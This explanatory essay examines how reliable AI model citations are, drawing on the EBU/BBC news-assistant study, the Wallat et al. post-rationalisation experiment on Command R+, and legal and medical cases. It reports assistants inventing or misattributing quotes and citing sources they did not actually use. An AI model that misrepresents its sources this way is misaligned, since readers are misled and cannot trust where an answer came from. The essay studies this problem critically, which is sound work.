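| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, so the overall figure doesn't represent any of the four assistants well. Their rates of accuracy problems were much closer, at 18% to 22%, which shows that an assistant's citations can be far less reliable than its facts.

Quotation marks were not a reliable sign that someone had used those words. Of the 1,053 responses with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity quoted a union leader as warning of "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts". Two other quotes in the response seem to have been made up. A text search of the source would have exposed all three, but it would not have caught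 ChatGPT's mistake about a minerals deal. The words "balanced and fair" were in the source, but ChatGPT attributed them to President Zelensky instead of the Ukrainian minister who said them.

Some citations supported the claim but were misleading. Asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. A program could flag the old article by its date, but recognising satire takes judgement. In law, a judge's dissent can likewise contain exactly the words a lawyer needs without being the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* points out that blog posts, dissents and statutes don't justify the same kinds of claim.

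The EBU study asked assistants to prefer one broadcaster, which most users don't do and which may make an assistant stretch that broadcaster's articles to fit the question. The journalists also worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they use news. But they give detailed examples that readers can check, and they report a large improvement as well as problems. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no results from a 2026 round appear to have been published.

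### Citations added after the answer

A model may produce an answer from memory and then find a passage to match, so a citation doesn't always show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced the claim. For example, a model can answer from memory that Berlin is Germany's capital and cite a page that states this without having used the page. It may even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

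They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents, on questions from Natural Questions with passages from Wikipedia. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of another document, where it had no context and supported nothing.
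4. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.

When the model cited the altered document for the phrase, the researchers took this as a sign that it was matching words instead of using the content. The new answer contained the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the rates below refer to those cases.

| Altered document | Cited for the added phrase |
|---|---|
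| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues describe this in their summary as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is too strong. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to mislead it, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The model could also have used one document to write the answer and then wrongly added the altered one as further support. The experiment does show that this model often cited a passage because it contained the right words. The researchers tested one model, in a compressed version, and acknowledge that others may behave differently.

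A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true doesn't need a faithful citation, as long as the cited passage supports the claim. If a lawyer remembers a rule and then finds the case that established it, her citation is still good because the court can read the case.

A model that starts with an answer and looks for support may pass over sources that contradict it, and the reader can't see what was left out. Magesh and colleagues suspected something like this in Westlaw's tool, which stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Each remaining citation can be correct even when the selection as a whole is misleading.

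It also matters to a company that expects answers to change with its documents. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. A model that answers from the policy will give 14 days, while one that answers from memory may still give 30 and cite the policy. Before the change, both would have given the same answer with the same correct citation. Wallat and colleagues propose testing for this difference by altering the relevant information in the source and checking whether the answer or its citation changes. A developer can run this test without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

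### The cost of checking

Citations help only if someone checks them, and checking can take longer than asking the question. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked a model's citations because they lacked time. About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library. These people often have no access to commercial legal databases. Those who do have access may trust the tool too much. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

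Citations may also make readers less inclined to check. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said that looking at a model's references gave them a sense of security. One preferred Perplexity because it lists its sources. Some judged an answer by how reliable its sources were, which is sensible but doesn't show that those sources support the answer. The EBU's journalists thought that many sources and a confident tone together gave responses a misleading air of authority. A review of patient information, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that invented references can create a false sense of legitimacy.

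These are interviews and expert opinions, so they don't measure how much trust a citation adds when it supports nothing. An experiment could measure this by showing people the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none, and recording how much they trust the answer and who opens the citations. If irrelevant citations raised trust as much as supporting ones, adding citations to an assistant's answers could leave readers worse off, because they would be more confident without being better informed.

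Developers can make checking easier. A program can confirm that every source exists and that every quote matches its source, and reject the answer if either check fails. The interface can then show the quoted passage beside each claim, so that the reader doesn't have to search the document. In the privacy policy example, the reader can see in a few seconds that "account data" is not "all customer data", but would still have to read the policy to find the sentence about backups.
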